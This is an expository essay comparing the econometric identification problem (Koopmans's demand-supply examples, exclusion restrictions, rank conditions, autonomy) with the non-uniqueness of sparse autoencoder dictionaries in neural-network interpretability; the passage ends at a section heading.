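# Econometric identification and the interpretation of sparse features in neural networks

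## What problem do economists and interpretability researchers share?

Identification is the question of what researchers could learn about a mechanism from an unlimited supply of the data it produces. Economists at the Cowles Commission for Research in Economics, then based in Chicago, gave the question its modern form in the 1940s while trying to infer the behaviour of buyers, sellers and investors from economic statistics. They found that quite different accounts of that behaviour could fit the same statistics perfectly. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does from its internal computations, now face the same kind of problem. They break a network's internal states into sums of simpler pieces, but many different sets of pieces add up to the same states.

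### From observations to equations

Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, split statistical inference into two steps. The investigator first infers the probability distribution of the observations, then uses that distribution to infer the equations of economic behaviour that produced it. More observations help only with the first step. To study the second step alone, Koopmans assumed that the investigator knows the distribution exactly, which no finite sample allows. *A general theory of identification* (2020) credits him with coining the word "identifiability".

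His opening example is a market for a single commodity with price p and quantity q. Leaving out the constants, the two equations are

q + αp = u (demand)
q + γp = v (supply)

Here u is a shift in demand and v is a shift in supply. Both are latent variables, which means that the investigator doesn't observe them but assumes they help generate the observed data.

If α = 1 and γ = −1, a price rise of one unit cuts purchases by one unit and raises the amount on offer by one unit. Koopmans imagines a prankster who knows the true equations, adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation, and presents the sum as demand. The prankster also adds two fifths of the demand equation to three fifths of the supply equation and presents that sum as supply. With the slopes above, a price rise of one unit cuts purchases by only a third of a unit on the false demand curve and raises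 the amount on offer by only a fifth of a unit on the false supply curve. Both curves still slope the right way. Every price and quantity that satisfies the true pair of equations also satisfies the false pair, so no amount of market data can distinguish them. The difference would still matter to a government, because a tax of one unit on each purchase reduces sales by half a unit under the true equations and by an eighth of a unit under the false ones.

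The Cowles vocabulary has precise terms for this situation. A structure is one fully specified set of equations together with one distribution of the latent variables. A model is the set of all structures that the investigator's assumptions allow. Machine-learning researchers use "model" for the neural network itself, but here the word keeps its Cowles meaning. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they give the observed data exactly the same distribution. The true pair of equations and the false pair, each with its own distribution of shifts, are two such structures. A parameter is identified if it has the same value in every structure of the model that is observationally equivalent to the true one. Neither slope in the example is identified.

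Identification therefore depends on the model as well as the data. Koopmans notes in a footnote that the fraud could be detected if the model specified a property such as the independence of the two shifts, u and v, because the prankster's shifts are both mixtures of u and v and would not be independent. More often, the Cowles economists relied on exclusion restrictions, which assume that a particular variable does not appear in a particular equation.

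The coefficient of 1 on q in both equations has a different status. Doubling every term of the demand equation would change nothing about the buyers, so the investigator needs a rule for choosing among the multiples, and any rule will do. Such a rule is called a normalisation, and it picks one of many equivalent descriptions without claiming that the chosen one is true.

A lack of identification is different from a shortage of data, but the two are easy to confuse because both leave an investigator unsure of the answer. An economist with twenty annual observations is unsure of everything, including the average price. A century of observations would reduce the uncertainty about the average price but none of the uncertainty about the two slopes. Lewbel (2018) explains in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of identification in econometrics, that if a parameter is not identified, nobody can hope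 to find a consistent estimator for it, meaning one that approaches the true value as data accumulate.

### Activations, dictionaries and codes

For each input, every layer of a neural network computes a vector of numbers called the activation. Researchers once hoped to interpret these numbers one at a time, but a single number often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks represent more properties of their inputs than they have numbers, and that each property corresponds to a direction in activation space instead of one coordinate.

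If that is right, and if only a few properties are present in any one input, then a sparse dictionary should exist: a set of directions such that each activation is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them. The list of weights for one activation, mostly zeros, is its code. Write the activation as h, the directions as the columns of a matrix D, and the code as z. The claim is then that

h = Dz

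up to a small error. A feature is one column of D together with its weight in the code.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find such a dictionary and to compute the codes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, set out the standard design. An encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds an offset and, in the usual version, replaces negative results with zero, which gives z. A decoder multiplies z by D to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts encoder and decoder together to minimise the average of

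‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

over a large collection of activations. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the absolute weights, multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses, and it pushes weights towards zero. A count of the non-zero weights would measure sparsity more directly, but small changes in the weights almost never change the count, so training by gradients could not use it. Another common design, the top-k SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest weights for each activation; Barez and colleagues report values of k between 32 and 150. The dictionary normally has several times as many columns as the activation has numbers.

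### Why a good fit cannot choose the dictionary

Let T be any invertible square matrix with one row and one column for each feature. Then

h = Dz = (DT)(T⁻¹z)

because T and T⁻¹ cancel. The columns of DT are blends of the columns of D, and the new codes T⁻¹z undo the blending. The reconstruction is the same, number for number, and where h = Dz holds only approximately the error is the same as well.

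Suppose that, in two dimensions, the direction (1, 0) stands for French text and (0, 1) for legal text, and that a passage produces the activation (3, 1). With these two directions as the dictionary, the code is also (3, 1), meaning strongly French and somewhat legal. Now let T have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The columns of DT are also (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the new code is (2, 1), since 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (3, 1). An investigator using this second dictionary would report one feature for text that is both French and legal, with weight 2, and another for text that is French as opposed to legal, with weight 1. Both dictionaries reconstruct this and every other passage without error, so more data would not help the investigator choose between them.

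In Cowles terms, D with the distribution of z and DT with the distribution of T⁻¹z are observationally equivalent structures. This is the same trick the prankster played, applied to the columns of D instead of to equations.

Something other than the fit must therefore lead an SAE to D rather than to a blend of its columns. Part of this constraint comes from the encoder, which has to produce the codes in a single step and without negative weights. Most of it is meant to come from sparsity. In the example, an activation of (2, 0) takes one feature from the first dictionary and two from the second, while (2, 2) takes two from the first and one from the second. Which dictionary a preference for few features favours therefore depends on which activations are common. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that each SAE design imposes structural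 assumptions about how a network encodes concepts.

When D has more columns than the activation has numbers, the code may also not be unique, even after the investigator has fixed D. For example, if D contains the French and legal directions plus a third column, (1, 1), the activation (1, 1) can be coded as the third column alone or as the sum of the other two. Barez and colleagues note that several sparse codes can fit the same activation when columns are far from perpendicular, and they think this is probably unavoidable in large language networks.

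### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Some choices of T are harmless. If T reorders the columns, only the feature numbers change, so feature 17 might become feature 4. If T multiplies a column by a positive number, the corresponding weight is divided by the same number. If T flips a column's sign, the weight's sign flips too, though an SAE with non-negative weights rules this out. A normalisation can settle such differences, and SAE training usually includes one that requires every column of D to have length 1. This also prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking all the weights and lengthening all the columns, which would not increase sparsity.

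An arbitrary scale is harmless only if nobody interprets it. Lewbel gives the example of a survey that asks people whether they would pay more than a stated price for a product. Many economic quantities do not depend on how the statistician scales the coefficients, but average willingness to pay is an amount in dollars, so an arbitrary scale gives the wrong answer. Similarly, when a researcher says that one feature is "twice as active" as another, the comparison depends on the lengths of the two decoder columns. In their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) therefore ask researchers to record how they normalised the decoder.

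Mixing does harm that no convention can repair, because it changes what each feature is. Researchers often delete a feature to find out what it contributes. With the original dictionary, deleting the first feature from the activation (3, 1) leaves (0, 1), a legal passage with the French removed. With the blended dictionary, it leaves (1, −1), which is still French and less legal than before. Deleting the first feature is therefore a different experiment in each dictionary, even though both dictionaries fit every activation equally well.

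### Uniqueness and truth

Suppose that a researcher adds an assumption strong enough to make D unique, apart from the order, sign and scale of its columns. Those columns could be the variables that the network's later layers compute with, or they could be only a result of the assumption.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, name the two halves of this question. Statistical identifiability means that a method learns the same thing every time, up to stated ambiguities such as order and sign. Structural identifiability means that what it learns agrees with the variables that actually generated the data. A method can have the first property without the second. For example, principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them. It normally finds the same directions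 every time it is run on the same data, but that is no reason to think the process that generated the data uses perpendicular directions.

For SAEs, the gap is hard to close by inspection. On synthetic data, a researcher can compare the learned dictionary with the one that generated the data, but a real language network has no known dictionary to compare against. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat recovery of a specified latent structure and faithfulness to the network's own computation as separate claims that need separate evidence. True features may also not exist, and Barez and colleagues allow for this by including the condition "if such features exist" in their definition of identifiability for SAEs. Economists had less reason to worry about this, since nobody doubted that markets contain buyers and sellers.

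The economists worried about assumptions that investigators adopt to get a unique answer. Koopmans and Reiersol (1950) gave identification theory its general form in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*. They insisted that a model should rest on prior knowledge of the phenomenon, and possibly on simplicity, but never on the wish to identify the quantities that interest the researcher. That warning seems to apply to sparsity, which researchers value partly because it makes dictionaries recoverable and readable.

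### Shared history and comparison

One documented link between the two fields is factor analysis, the method by which psychologists explain scores on many tests by a few underlying abilities. In a 1950 paper, Koopmans and Reiersol worked through an example from factor analysis and thanked L. L. Thurstone, its leading American exponent, for discussions. In their version, a person's test scores are a matrix of "factor loadings" times the person's unobserved abilities, plus a part unique to each test. They showed that, without further restrictions, the true loadings matrix multiplied by any invertible matrix accounts for the scores equally well. This is the mixing ambiguity of the dictionary equation, and they noted that it parallels the mixing of economic equations.

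| | Commodity market | Factor analysis | Sparse dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | price and quantity | test scores | activation h |
| Latent | shifts u and v | abilities, plus a part unique to each test | code z |
| Unknown coefficients | slopes of demand and supply | factor loadings | dictionary D |
| What mixing does | replaces each equation by a weighted sum of both | blends the columns of loadings | blends the columns of D |

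Koopmans and Reiersol's theorems do not apply directly to SAEs, because two of their assumptions fail. They assumed that no column of loadings is a weighted sum of the others, which is impossible in a dictionary with more columns than rows. They also assumed normally distributed abilities, but a code that is mostly zeros is far from normally distributed.

Independent component analysis, a later method that separates mixed signals by assuming that their sources are statistically independent, faces the same ambiguity, but its connection to the economists is looser. Nelson and colleagues trace the idea of structural identifiability to Koopmans and Reiersol, find a descendant of it in Judea Pearl's 1995 work on causal diagrams, and suggest that this "perhaps" helped bring the idea into the literature on independent components. Barez and colleagues trace SAEs to 1990s research on sparse coding,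 when neuroscientists compared decompositions of natural images with the activity of cells in the visual cortex and engineers represented signals with large dictionaries. SAEs therefore resemble the Cowles Commission's work mainly in form, and anyone who wants to draw lessons from the resemblance has to argue for them.

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) treats extracting concepts with SAEs as identifying a generative model, which is close to the Cowles question. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) applies an idea from econometrics, the identified set, to the scores that researchers use to select features. The identified set contains every value of a quantity that is consistent with the distribution of the data.

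Lin and Liu (2026) make the most explicit use of the precedent in *Position*, a position paper on mechanistic interpretability with a section headed "The Econometrics Precedent". They argue that interpretability researchers who make causal claims should state the assumptions that identify those claims, as economists learned to do. For SAEs they list four such assumptions, including that the dictionary is the network's true basis and not "an arbitrary rotation" of it. They found no section devoted to identification assumptions in ten hand-picked papers or in a further thirty. The ten are a small sample, and the result for the thirty is weak evidence because the coders worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details, where they could not have seen such a section.

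Lin and Liu take the habit of disclosure from econometrics, and they say plainly that they are not importing any particular technique. A closer comparison is between the restrictions that identify an economic equation and the sparsity that researchers count on to identify a dictionary. That comparison depends on how the economic restrictions worked.

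## How did the Cowles Commission get from data to structural equations?

Economists had been running into the identification problem for three decades before the Cowles Commission gave it a general treatment. In 1914 the American economist Henry L. Moore fitted straight lines to records of prices and quantities and interpreted them as demand curves. For some producer goods the line sloped upwards, and Moore believed he had discovered a new type of demand curve. Gilbert and Qin (2005), in *The First Fifty Years of Modern Econometrics*, report that the economists R. A. Lehfeldt and Philip G. Wright thought he had much more likely found a supply curve.

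E. J. Working (1927) explained how such a mix-up could happen in *What Do Statistical "Demand Curves" Show?* Each year's price and quantity mark the point where that year's demand and supply curves cross. If supply moves a lot from year to year while demand hardly moves, the points lie close to the demand curve, and a line fitted to them approximates that curve. If demand moves much more than supply, the fitted line approximates the supply curve instead.

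Economists soon found practical remedies. In 1928 Wright used an additional factor correlated with one of the two curves but not the other, and in 1930 the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen put different explanatory variables into the two equations. Ragnar Frisch, in Oslo, argued that investigators should start with an explicit theoretical structure and use it to interpret their statistics.

Frisch's student Trygve Haavelmo restated the problem in terms of probability. In *Haavelmo's Identification Theory*, Aldrich (1994) calls the theory in Haavelmo's 1944 monograph the first in econometrics to deal with identification in models with random elements. In *Trygve Haavelmo at the Cowles Commission*, Bjerkholt (2013) recounts that Haavelmo arrived in the United States in June 1939 with money for about nine months and went straight to a Cowles conference, where he met the mathematician Abraham Wald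 and the economist Jacob Marschak. Wald helped him with the mathematics, and Marschak, who became the Commission's research director in 1943, built its programme largely on Haavelmo's ideas. Leonid Hurwicz then generalised the concept of identification, and Koopmans, Herman Rubin and Roy Leipnik worked out the criteria for systems of linear equations.

### A market with known numbers

The method is easiest to follow in a market where the true equations are known to the reader but not to the investigator. Suppose they are

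q = 10 − p + u (demand)
q = 2 + p + v (supply)

where p is the price, q is the quantity, and the shifts u and v both average zero. The investigator's model says that both curves are straight lines, that demand slopes down and that supply slopes up. It leaves the correlation between u and v free. This is a cautious choice, since one event can move buyers and sellers together. In the early 1930s Frisch criticised Wassily Leontief for a method that depended on independent errors in the two equations.

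Since buyers and sellers trade the same quantity, the two right-hand sides must be equal, which gives

p = 4 + (u − v)/2
q = 6 + (u + v)/2

An increase in demand raises both price and quantity. An increase in supply lowers the price and raises the quantity.

Now suppose that the investigator does what Moore did and fits a line that predicts q from p. The slope of that line is the covariance of p and q divided by the variance of p. If u and v happen to be uncorrelated, with variances Var(u) and Var(v), the slope is

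(Var(u) − Var(v)) / (Var(u) + Var(v))

When the variances are equal, the slope is 0. The investigator would conclude that price is unrelated to quantity, even though each one-unit rise in price leads buyers in this market to buy one unit less and sellers to offer one unit more. If supply has nine times the variance of demand, the slope is −0.8, which is fairly close to the demand slope of −1. This formula expresses Working's point, but it is of little help to the investigator, who would first need to know the two variances and cannot calculate them from prices and quantities without already knowing the curves.

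The prankster from Koopmans's example can exploit this. Two thirds of the demand equation plus one third of the supply equation, and two fifths of the first plus three fifths of the second, now give

q = 22/3 − p/3 + (2u + v)/3 (false demand)
q = 26/5 + p/5 + (2u + 3v)/5 (false supply)

With no shifts, the false curves cross at a price of 4 and a quantity of 6, as the true ones do. If u and v are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the shifts in the false equations have a correlation of about 0.87, which this model allows.

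If the shifts are normally distributed, two averages, two variances and one covariance fully describe the distribution of price and quantity. The structure has seven unknowns, two more than these five numbers can determine: two slopes, two intercepts, and the two variances and one covariance of the shifts. Assuming that the shifts are uncorrelated would remove only one unknown. It would rule out the prankster's pair above, but not another pair with slopes of −2 and 1/2, because in this market any downward slope and upward slope whose product is −1 give uncorrelated shifts.

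### What rainfall adds

Koopmans next supposes that the commodity is an agricultural product and that its supply depends on rainfall during a critical period of growth. Let r be rainfall, measured from its average, and let each extra unit of rain add two units to the quantity that sellers offer at any given price:

q = 10 − p + u (demand)
q = 2 + p + 2r + v (supply)

The investigator knows that rain may enter the supply equation, but doesn't know the number 2. The exclusion restriction is the assumption that rain does not enter the demand equation, so at a given price buyers purchase the same amount after a wet season as after a dry one. A second assumption is that rainfall is exogenous, meaning that it affects the market but the market doesn't affect it. Koopmans expresses this as statistical independence between r and the pair of shifts u and v. He admits that the example is rough, because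 for most crops a higher price increases supply only after a delay. He thinks an almost immediate response is more plausible for gathering wild fruit.

Solving the equations again gives

p = 4 − r + (u − v)/2
q = 6 + r + (u + v)/2

Economists call these two equations the reduced form. Each one expresses a variable that the market determines in terms of rainfall and a random remainder. Because rainfall is independent of the remainder, ordinary regression works here. With enough data, a regression of price on rainfall gives −1 and a regression of quantity on rainfall gives 1. The investigator needs no knowledge of either curve to obtain these numbers, and their ratio is

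1 / (−1) = −1

which is the slope of demand.

The ratio works because rain moves the supply curve but not the demand curve. In years when r = −1, the average price is 5 and the average quantity is 5. In years when r = 1, the average price is 3 and the average quantity is 7. Both points lie on the line q = 10 − p, and two points determine a line. Gilbert and Qin credit Tinbergen's 1930 study with this procedure, which later became known as indirect least squares.

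A direct regression of quantity on price would still give the wrong answer, because demand shifts as well. If rainfall, u and v each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, the regression slope is −2/3. The calculation therefore has to use the exclusion restriction, since rainfall's effect on supply isn't enough by itself.

### Catching the prankster

If the prankster mixes the equations in the same proportions as before, rainfall comes along with the supply equation.

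| | Equation | Does the model allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| True demand | q = 10 − p + u | yes |
| False demand | q = 22/3 − p/3 + (2/3)r + (2u + v)/3 | no, because rain appears in it |
| True supply | q = 2 + p + 2r + v | yes |
| False supply | q = 26/5 + p/5 + (6/5)r + (2u + 3v)/5 | yes |

Mixing in any amount of the supply equation puts rainfall into the false demand equation, but the model's demand equation has no rainfall term. The prankster might try to hide this by counting (2/3)r as part of the random shift in demand. Koopmans rules this out because the shift would then depend on rainfall, and the model assumes the two are independent. An investigator could check this by comparing the average level of demand in the dry and wet years above. Under the false slope, that level is q + p/3, which averages 6⅔ in the dry years and 8 in the wet ones, whereas under the true slope it is q + p,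 which averages 10 in both.

Both assumptions are necessary for this argument. If rain could enter demand, the false equation would have a permitted form. If rain could be correlated with the shifts, the prankster could include it in them.

The supply equation remains unidentified. The false version gives rain a coefficient of 6/5 instead of 2, which is consistent with the model because the model allows rain in the equation without specifying its coefficient. An investigator with unlimited data would know how buyers respond to price, but would know only that sellers offer more when the price rises.

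Identifying supply requires a variable that shifts only demand, so Koopmans adds consumers' income. If each unit of income i, again measured from its average, adds one unit to demand, and income does not enter the supply equation, then each unit of income raises both price and quantity by half a unit. The ratio of the two effects is 1, the true slope of supply. Koopmans warns that treating income as exogenous is a simplification, since sales in any market affect somebody's income.

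A different kind of assumption can also identify the supply equation. Suppose that rain has already identified the demand equation, and that the model now requires the shift in demand, u, to be independent of the shift in supply, v. Only the true supply equation meets this requirement, because mixing in any part of the demand equation adds u to the supply shift. When the shifts are normal, independence alone could not identify either slope, but it is enough to identify the second once rain has identified the first.

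Sometimes a model identifies only part of an equation. Koopmans describes a demand equation that includes this year's income and last year's income, paired with a supply equation that includes neither. Every variable in the supply equation also appears in the demand equation, so the prankster can mix supply into demand and change the price slope at will. This multiplies both income coefficients by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The data can therefore be used to estimate how much last year's income matters to buyers relative to this year's, but not how buyers respond to price.

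### If it rains and nothing happens

All of this depends on rain affecting supply. If its true coefficient is zero, neither price nor quantity responds to rain, and the ratio that gave the demand slope becomes 0/0. The prankster's false demand equation then has no rain term, so it has exactly the form the model requires.

In this case the true structure has changed but the investigator's model has not, since the model allows rain to enter the supply equation but does not require it. Identification can therefore fail for some structures in a model and hold for others, and the investigator does not know in advance which structure is true.

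Koopmans and Reiersol show that this particular uncertainty can be tested statistically. The responses of price and quantity to rain are parameters of the reduced form, so the data always contain information about them. If both are zero, rain cannot identify the demand equation. The test matters because, even when both responses are zero, their estimates in any finite sample will differ slightly from zero by chance, and dividing one by the other gives a number that looks like a slope. Fisher warns in the encyclopedia article *Statistical Identifiability* that estimates of this kind can be computed even when no consistent estimator exists.

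### Why mixing is the only fraud

The central theorem, which Koopmans and Reiersol take from Koopmans's work with Rubin and Leipnik, shows that adding equations together is the only way to change a linear system without changing how well it fits the data. If there were other ways, ruling out this one would prove little.

Collect the variables that the system determines, such as price and quantity, in a list y, and the exogenous variables in a list z. The equations are

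By + Γz = u

where B and Γ are tables of coefficients with one row for each equation, and u is the list of shifts. B must be invertible, so that the equations determine y. The theorem also assumes that no exogenous variable is an exact linear function of the others and that shifts in different periods are independent, although shifts in the same period may be correlated. It states that two structures are observationally equivalent if and only if some invertible matrix T turns one into the other:

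B* = TB, Γ* = TΓ, u* = Tu

In other words, every equation of the second structure is a weighted sum of the equations of the first.

The reasoning behind it is short. Solving for y gives the reduced form,

y = Πz + B⁻¹u, where Π = −B⁻¹Γ

Two equivalent structures must have the same Π, because Π describes how the average of y varies with z, which the investigator can obtain from the data. Take any second structure with the same Π, and let T = B*B⁻¹, so that TB = B*. Since Γ* = −B*Π, it follows that Γ* = B*B⁻¹Γ = TΓ. The shifts must also match, so u* has the same distribution as Tu.

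This turns identification into an algebra problem. To find out whether the restrictions identify an equation, an investigator only has to check whether some other weighted sum of the equations also satisfies them. The investigator doesn't have to imagine every possible alternative account of the market, provided that the true structure is linear and in the model.

### Counting exclusions

Suppose a system has G equations, and we alter one of them by adding a weighted sum of the other G − 1. The altered equation can pass for the true one only if it excludes the same variables. Each excluded variable therefore imposes one condition on the G − 1 weights, because its contributions from the other equations must cancel out. Setting all the weights to zero always satisfies these conditions and leaves the true equation unchanged. The equation is identified if no other weights satisfy them.

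In a model of G equations, the order condition for identifying an equation requires that it exclude at least G − 1 of the model's variables. With fewer exclusions, some mixture of that equation with the others would also satisfy the restrictions, and the data could not distinguish the two. The rank condition requires that G − 1 of the conditions the exclusions place on the mixture's weights be independent. To check this, the investigator tabulates the excluded variables' coefficients in the other G − 1 equations, with one row per equation, and tests whether the table has rank G − 1. The order condition is necessary but not sufficient for identification, while the rank condition is both when the model's only restrictions are exclusions and a normalisation.

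In the rainfall market G is 2, so an equation needs one exclusion. Demand excludes rain, so it meets the order condition. The table for the rank condition has a single entry, the coefficient of rain in the supply equation, so its rank is 1 unless that coefficient is zero. Supply excludes nothing, so it fails the order condition.

Koopmans applies the criteria to a dispute from the early 1940s about investment. The starting model has three equations. One defines savings S as equal to investment I, and the other two are behavioural equations that explain savings and investment, respectively, by this year's and last year's national income. Each behavioural equation needs to exclude two of the model's variables but excludes only one, the variable that the other explains. Because savings always equal investment, both equations relate the same amount of money to the same two incomes, so statistics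 cannot separate them.

The economist Mordecai Ezekiel had tried to avoid this problem by dividing investment into four categories: plant and equipment, housing, temporary changes in inventories and consumer credit, and the net contribution of foreign trade and the government budget. This gives six equations, each of which must exclude at least five variables to be identified. Koopmans points out that the division alone doesn't identify them. If all four categories depended on the same two incomes, the savings equation would exclude only the four investment variables, one fewer than it needs. The equations become identified because Ezekiel added a housing cycle that affects only housing investment and an outside influence that affects only trade and the budget.

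A smaller version, which Koopmans puts in a footnote, shows how the rank condition works. Separate public works P from the rest of investment, Q, and treat P as exogenous. The equations are

S − Q − P = 0
S = a₀ + a₁Y + a₂Y₋₁ + u
Q = b₀ + b₁Y + b₂Y₋₁ + v

where Y is this year's income and Y₋₁ last year's. The savings equation excludes Q and P. To disguise it, the prankster adds λ times the first equation and μ times the third, both written with all variables on the left. Q then appears with the coefficient μ − λ, and P with −λ. Both must be zero, so λ and μ must be zero too, and the savings equation is identified. Without public works, only the condition μ − λ = 0 would remain, and any equal pair of weights would satisfy it.

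The rank condition depends on unknown coefficients, whereas the order condition only requires counting exclusions. An equation that meets the order condition also meets the rank condition for almost all values of the coefficients, unless restrictions on the other equations make it fail for every value. According to Fisher, this has led investigators to neglect the rank condition in particular problems, which he warns can be dangerous because the exception does occur. For example, two excluded variables count as two conditions, but they provide only one independent condition if the model makes them enter the other equations in the same proportion.

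### More restrictions than necessary

When an equation has exactly as many exclusions as identification requires, the investigator gets one answer and cannot check it. If one variable affects only supply, for example, the data give one ratio, and any value of that ratio is compatible with the exclusion. Koopmans and Reiersol say that in this case none of the identifying restrictions can be tested.

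An additional exclusion changes that. Suppose that supply also depends on the wages of fruit pickers, w, and that the model excludes wages from demand as well:

q = 10 − p + u (demand)
q = 2 + p + 2r − w + v (supply)

If wages are exogenous and measured from their average, a one-unit increase in wages raises the price by half a unit and lowers the quantity by half a unit, so wages give a demand slope of −1, just as rain does. Either variable alone would have been enough to identify the slope. The second exclusion is therefore an overidentifying restriction, and the two slopes could have differed.

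Suppose that excluding wages from the demand equation is a mistake, because pickers also buy fruit and buy more when their wages are higher. Let the true demand equation be q = 10 − p + w/2 + u. Solving the system again shows that a one-unit rise in wages raises the price by 3/4 and lowers the quantity by 1/4. The ratio of the quantity change to the price change is therefore −1/3 for wages, but still −1 for rain. With enough data, the investigator would see that the two exclusions cannot both be right.

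The disagreement does not show which exclusion to drop. An investigator who trusted the exclusion of wages would accept the price slope of −1/3 and conclude that rain affects demand, with a coefficient of 2/3. Both numbers match the prankster's false demand equation. Choosing between that equation and the true one still requires knowledge of buyers.

The two ratios can also agree when both exclusions are false. Suppose that rain reduces demand by one unit, wages still raise it by half a unit, and supply is as before. Rain and wages then enter demand in the same proportion as they enter supply, so both ratios are −1/3 and the test detects no error. The test detects only disagreement between the restrictions, so it misses restrictions that are wrong in matching ways. Koopmans and Reiersol write that when additional restrictions survive a test, an investigator depends less on prior information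 but still depends on it.

By 1950 T. W. Anderson and Rubin had developed formal tests of overidentifying restrictions. Koopmans was already concerned about how economists would use such tests. An investigator can test one assumption while taking the others for granted, but there are usually several ways to divide a model into tested and untested parts, and statistical theory had no way to express how much a successful test supports the whole model. If the investigator uses the same data to choose the model and then to estimate it, the margins of error no longer have their usual meaning. The tests also assume that one of the hypotheses being compared is exactly true, but nobody believes that of a linear model.

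### Where the restrictions should come from

The data cannot supply all the restrictions, so the structural equations depend on how the investigator chooses the rest. Koopmans and Reiersol held that a model must be based on prior knowledge and not on the wish for identification. They stated this rule while discussing whether identification is part of the ordinary task of specifying a statistical model. They were willing to include it, provided that investigators resisted the temptation to break the rule, which they treated as a matter of "scientific honesty".

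Koopmans listed four kinds of prior knowledge in economics: general observation of people's motives, whether by introspection, interviews or experience; knowledge of laws and institutions, such as tax schedules and price controls; knowledge of technology; and careful definitions of the variables. Excluding rainfall from the demand equation would come under the first, because it is a claim about why people buy fruit, and someone could dispute it by talking to buyers.

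Koopmans applied the rule to Ezekiel's equation for housing investment, which included current income and a housing cycle but left out last year's income. He put last year's income back into the equation, because its omission "could hardly be made the basis for a claim of identifiability". He also objected that Ezekiel had obtained the housing cycle by fitting a smooth curve to the housing investment figures themselves. A variable made from the series it is supposed to explain adds no outside knowledge. Koopmans accepted the cycle only as a stand-in for things an investigator could observe separately, such as rents, building costs and the number of families.

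The rule is hard to enforce. One investigator may exclude rainfall from the demand equation after finding that buyers ignore it, and another because the equation could not otherwise be estimated. If the equation has only as many exclusions as it needs to be identified, both write down the same model and get the same slope, and no statistical test can distinguish them. They differ only in their reasons, and by 1960 critics such as T.-C. Liu were complaining that economists often excluded variables just to get an estimate.

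## Why did economists need identification before calling a parameter structural?

Koopmans ended his 1949 paper by asking why economists should postulate equations behind the data at all. If science aims at reliable prediction, the probability distribution of prices and quantities might seem enough, since it gives the best forecast of one variable from the others.

He answered that the distribution is enough as long as the structure behind it stays the same. That structure can change on its own, as when consumers' tastes shift, or deliberately, as when a government sets new income tax rates. Either way, the economist has to derive a new distribution from the old one by altering the parameters that the change affects and keeping the rest. If the old distribution is compatible with several values of those parameters, it is usually compatible with several forecasts too.

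### A tax on fruit

Take the fruit market without rain, where demand is q = 10 − p + u, supply is q = 2 + p + v, and the averages are a price of 4 and a quantity of 6. The government now introduces a tax of 2 on each unit, which sellers pay. If p is the price that buyers pay, sellers keep p − 2, and they offer what they used to offer at that lower price:

q = 2 + (p − 2) + v = p + v

Buyers behave as before, so the demand equation stays the same. The two curves now cross at a price of 5 and a quantity of 5.

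An economist who believed the prankster's equations would go through the same steps. The false supply curve becomes q = 26/5 + (p − 2)/5, and it meets the false demand curve, q = 22/3 − p/3, at a price of 4.75 and a quantity of 5.75.

| | Before the tax | After it, from the true equations | After it, from the false equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price buyers pay | 4 | 5 | 4.75 |
| Price sellers keep | 4 | 3 | 2.75 |
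| Quantity | 6 | 5 | 5.75 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 10 | 11.5 |

Both pairs of equations fitted all the earlier data equally well, so the government could not have known from its records that revenue would fall 1.5 short.

A forecaster who used no equations of behaviour would do worse. If the two shifts are uncorrelated and equally variable, the line that best predicts quantity from price is flat, and the forecast is 6 at every price. That forecast was right for years before the tax, but afterwards the average quantity is 5 at every price. In a discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, one participant said that the link between a past regime and a future one may be the value of a parameter rather than the expected value of one variable given another. In this market, that parameter is the demand slope, which stays at −1 after the tax.

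Once the tax is in force, the data can distinguish the true equations from the false ones. Buyers move from a price of 4 and a quantity of 6 to a price of 5 and a quantity of 5, so the demand slope is −1. Sellers now keep 3 instead of 4 and supply 5 instead of 6, so the supply slope is 1. The tax therefore identifies both equations, provided that nothing else moved either curve on average, but the government had to decide on the tax before these data existed. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, calls evaluating a policy that a country has already tried a "table look-up exercise", since what happened before will happen again. Marschak's 1953 argument for structural parameters concerned a commodity tax that nobody had tried.

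### Autonomy

The true demand equation has a property that the false one lacks. Haavelmo had already named it autonomy in his 1944 monograph, taking the term from Frisch. A relation is autonomous to the extent that it continues to hold when other relations in the economy change. Haavelmo suggested imagining all the structures the economy might have. A relation is more autonomous if it holds in more of them.

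He explained the idea with a car. Speed tests on a flat, dry road would produce an accurate relation between accelerator position and top speed, which a driver could use to hold a chosen speed. But the relation would be useless for understanding the car, and it might fail as soon as any working part changed. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have far more autonomy, because they describe some parts of the car whatever happens in the others.

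Haavelmo called a relation confluent if it results from combining two or more relations of a system. A confluent relation never has more autonomy than the relations behind it, and usually has less. The prankster's equations are confluent, and it is easy to calculate how the tax breaks them. The false demand equation is two thirds of demand plus one third of supply. When the tax changes the supply equation to q = p + v, the same mixture becomes

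q = 20/3 − p/3 + (2u + v)/3

The intercept has fallen from 22/3 to 20/3, although no buyer has changed. The economist who used the false equations wrongly assumed that the demand curve in them would not shift when the government taxed sellers.

No calculation on the earlier data could have shown that the false pair was the confluent one, because the equations in each pair are mixtures of those in the other. Haavelmo concluded that finding autonomous relations takes factual knowledge and realistic assumptions about the world, not just logic. He added that autonomy is relative, since any system of relations might turn out to follow from a more basic one that holds under more kinds of change.

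### Structural for which changes?

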